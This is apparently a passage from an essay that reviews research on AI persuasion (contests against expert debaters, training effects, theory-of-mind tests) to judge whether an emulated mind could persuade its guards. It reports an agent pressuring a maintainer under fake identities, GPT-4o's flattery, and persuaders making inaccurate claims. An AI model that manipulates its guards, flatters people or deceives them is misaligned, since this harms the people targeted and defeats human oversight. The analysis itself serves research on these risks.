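Developers usually then tune the model to follow instructions and reward it for answers that people prefer, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes. Hundreds of millions of people talk to the resulting models.

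The later training visibly changes how a model responds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B before it had any of this training. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model wrote "George W. Bush", then continued with text about the governor of Florida, about John McCain and about an unrelated news item. A model that has had the later training just answers the question.

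Language models are also trained on far more text than an emulation would read. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token and 90,000 words per book, that is about 125 million books. An emulation that spent six subjective hours on each book would need about 86,000 subjective years, or 86 clock years at a speed-up of 1,000. A persuasive language model therefore doesn't show that an emulation could learn as much from a few thousand books.

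A language model has no inherited social brain and no childhood. An adult emulation has the benefit of both, so it should need much less reading to reach the same level. But the model also gets feedback that the emulation doesn't, through training on human judgements. Typically, a person compares two answers and picks the better one. This judgement depends on what the model wrote, but rating an answer is different from making a real decision in response to it, such as whether to buy a car.

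### Predicting people and influencing them

Some people doubt that AI will soon have good social skills, because it gets so little practice. Current systems learn about people mostly by reading, or from reward systems that imitate human preferences. This could teach them to predict what people will do, believe or want without teaching them how to influence it. Developers could let them practise on other AIs, which may be a poor substitute for people, or hire many people for them to practise with, which would be expensive. The doubters therefore expect even very advanced systems to remain rather bad at dealing with people.

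This is the difference between observing and intervening again, and an emulation would have the same trouble with it. But the doubters allow that general intelligence might produce good social skills without much practice, and that a system might persuade people without good social skills, for instance by knowing more than they do. A persuasive AI therefore wouldn't refute the argument by itself, because we would also need to know how it persuades.

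Others reply that AI companies already have records of an enormous number of conversations with their own chatbots, including some in which a user says the chatbot changed their mind. A company could train a model on these cases, which would give it more live practice than any human persuader has had. The model would then no longer be learning only from recordings of other people.

### Contests with expert persuaders

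*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the study that Clark summarised, is the best test so far of whether these systems can influence people. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

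The human persuaders included ordinary online workers and the top tenth of 1,154 such workers in a persuasion tournament. They also included 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best persuaders could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
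|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, the best individual human persuader's estimated effect was four points below the AI average.

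The human results also bear on how much practice helps. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, who had held only about 13 practice conversations each, despite having far more experience. But the canvassers were used to raising money, not arguing about policy by text.

The debaters' coaching resembled the corrections in DAgger. For eight hours, 43 of them used a tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have said at any moment. Afterward, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could have been chance.

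In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and about 21p more after talking to the AI. The AI's lead was 14.7p, compared with 10.8p in the earlier version of the paper that Clark described.

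In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT and some with another person, and neither conversation changed how much people gave. This may differ from the Save the Children result because a pound is easier to give away than a larger sum, or because everyone here knew whether they were talking to an AI.

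### Speed or skill

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way.

The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of humans and AIs in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. When the AI was slowed down, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned from it fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell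 by about seven.

Most of the AI's lead seems to come from delivering information quickly. The researchers told it to persuade by providing information, which may have made that result more likely. But human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

Even without its speed, the AI did as well as coached champions. *This House Debates AI* reports a similar result. Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. It won 51.2% of them according to independent raters and came sixth out of 21 on average score. Training mostly on human records can evidently make a system as good as skilled humans at composing an argument, at least with some feedback afterwards.

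An emulation would have the same advantage in speed. If it typed 40 words per minute, a 294-word message would take it just over seven subjective minutes, or less than half a second of clock time at a speed-up of 1,000. An emulated debater could therefore overwhelm people with facts drawn from books on the day it was scanned. It might become a superhuman persuader in text with little more than an encyclopaedia, without getting any better at understanding people.

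This advantage would mostly disappear in speech, because at 150 words per minute the same message takes about two minutes to say, however quickly the speaker thought of it. It might also be of little use against a guard, who has instructions to refuse. The participants had agreed to discuss policies, and many had no strong reason to keep their opinions.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted other advantages that have little to do with understanding people. An AI can draft many replies and send the best one, which an emulation could also do. Unlike an emulation, an AI never gets tired of a conversation.

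### What recordings and feedback contribute

We can separate the effects of reading more from those of feedback by comparing models that had different training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 people in Britain.

A model that has only learned to continue text is hard to test as a persuader, because it may write the other person's lines as well as its own. The closest models in the study were openly available ones that the researchers trained to imitate 100,000 general conversations, without rewarding them for being persuasive or pleasing anyone. One of these, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), moved opinions by about six points.

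That is slightly more than the ordinary online workers managed in the later contests, although the issues and control groups differed. Imitation alone can therefore produce a fairly ordinary persuader. But the general conversations came from ChatGPT, so the models may have picked up some effects of its feedback training.

Among the models tuned in this same way, ten times as much computing in the original training added about 1.8 points, or roughly 0.55 points per doubling. The extra computing went into larger networks as well as more text, whereas an emulation's brain would stay the same size, so the gain doesn't show how much an emulation would improve by reading more.

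The researchers then tried two ways of making the models more persuasive. They trained some to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which produced no reliable gain. They paired others with a separate model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change the listener's opinion. The persuader drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to change the listener's opinion most. This added 2.3 points on average and brought the small Llama model up to about nine points, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o.

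This result is partly due to better recordings, not just feedback. GPT-4o had held the 56,283 conversations, so the Llama models benefited from practice they hadn't done themselves. Engineers could add the same conversations to the emulation's library, along with each person's opinion before and after the conversation. Studying them all at nine minutes each would take the emulation about 8,400 subjective hours, or a little over eight clock hours. It could then draft a dozen replies of its own and choose among them.

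The conversations also avoid some of the trouble with the sales films, because the researchers assigned the AI's general strategy at random. The choice between telling stories and giving facts therefore didn't depend on the listener's mood, though the exact wording still depended on what the listener had said.

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't let researchers share most transcripts from the 2026 contests, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use transcripts labeled with their results to train a persuasive model. An emulation could also learn persuasion from these labeled transcripts, so its overseers might want to withhold them.

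Choosing between drafts helped the leading commercial models less, by about 0.6 points on average. But their developers' own training made a large difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, released several months apart and apparently similar in size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that 100 times more computing power would add only 3.2 points. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what it changed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from human judgements.

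Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their own experiences, worked less well than that basic instruction. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point. The models were therefore persuasive without adapting much to individuals, but the emulation might need to adapt to a particular guard.

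When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from an experiment with 835 participants that used written messages instead of conversations. Training a small model on recorded persuasive arguments increased its persuasive effect by 0.3 standard deviations, and further training on which arguments had worked better added almost nothing. But GPT-4's messages did no better than a neutral text, so the experiment may have been a poor test of persuasion.

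### Finding out what someone wants

Language models do well on many written tests of understanding people. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2025 study by Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro in which leading models beat humans on five tests of emotional intelligence. It also cites EmoBench, an earlier set of tests on which models did substantially worse than humans.

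However, high scores don't guarantee good conversation. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports that, among nine leading models, those best at recognising emotions often failed to stay empathetic during a conversation. Scores can also rise without better reasoning. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), small models trained with rewards improved on questions about other people's beliefs, but their written reasoning stopped making sense.

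*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) more directly tested the difference between predicting and influencing. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affected three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knew all nine effects, but the target didn't know four of them. The target would choose the persuader's proposal if it learned only two particular facts, but a different one if it learned everything, so a persuader who listed all the facts would lose.

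The AI persuader was o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Sometimes the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and otherwise it had to ask. The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, gave no other information and was unaffected by rhetoric. The next targets were people playing an assigned role, and the last were people with their own opinions.

| Target | Persuader | Success when it had to ask | Success when it could see |
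|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | Humans | 29% | 22% |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People playing a role | Humans | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own opinions | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own opinions | Humans | 37% | 54% |

With the program, o3 was excellent at using information about the target but no better than chance when it had to find that information out. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, found a similar weakness in OpenAI's o1-preview.

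Doubters would predict this weakness, but it mattered much less with real people. o3 persuaded about half of the people playing a role, even though it asked them hardly any questions. People often volunteered what they wanted. When two proposals looked equally good, they might choose the persuader's as a favour, whereas the program always kept its first choice. The exact percentages are uncertain because some of the human conditions had only about 20 games. Newer models may also be better at asking questions.

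An adult emulation would already know how to ask people what they want, so o3's weakness at this is little evidence of how an emulation would perform. The program may be more useful as evidence about guards. A guard who reveals nothing about himself and doesn't change his mind as a favour would be harder to persuade than most of the people in these experiments.

### Strangers, friends and longer dealings

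Language models can pass as human with strangers. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge chatted with a person and a machine at once, and judges took GPT-4.5 for the person in 73% of games. The researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike character. Without that instruction it didn't reliably pass, even though it had learned from text how such a person would talk.

Passing as a particular person is harder. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and tested it on 20 of his friends and colleagues. When the system competed with a friend pretending to be him, judges took the system for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, they chose him in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, both results could be chance. The paper also describes a test in which imitations did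 far better with strangers than with people who knew the person.

Friends, and anyone else who deals with a persuader repeatedly, can compare each new message with their past dealings. The contests with debaters and canvassers don't test persuasion under those conditions, because the persuaders and participants were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the humans they tested.

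Five to ten months after the persuasion attempts, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. The AI's effect on their ratings had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, participants got another £1 after about four and a half months, and their earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave. A persuader who needed an ally for a year would therefore have to keep persuading that person.

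Models have had mixed results outside experiments of this kind. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an agent that used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When one pointed out that nearly all the shop's customers were employees, Claude announced an end to the discounts but resumed them within days. Newer models later ran the shop better.

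Some people have nevertheless become very attached to a model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company soon restored it for paying customers. This shows that a system without a human upbringing can keep people's affection for months, although nobody had asked it to get them to do something they would otherwise refuse.

An update to GPT-4o earlier that year suggests what user feedback can add. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI attributed the flattery partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had learned from the ratings what people like to hear, but not when they would find it excessive, and users noticed almost at once.
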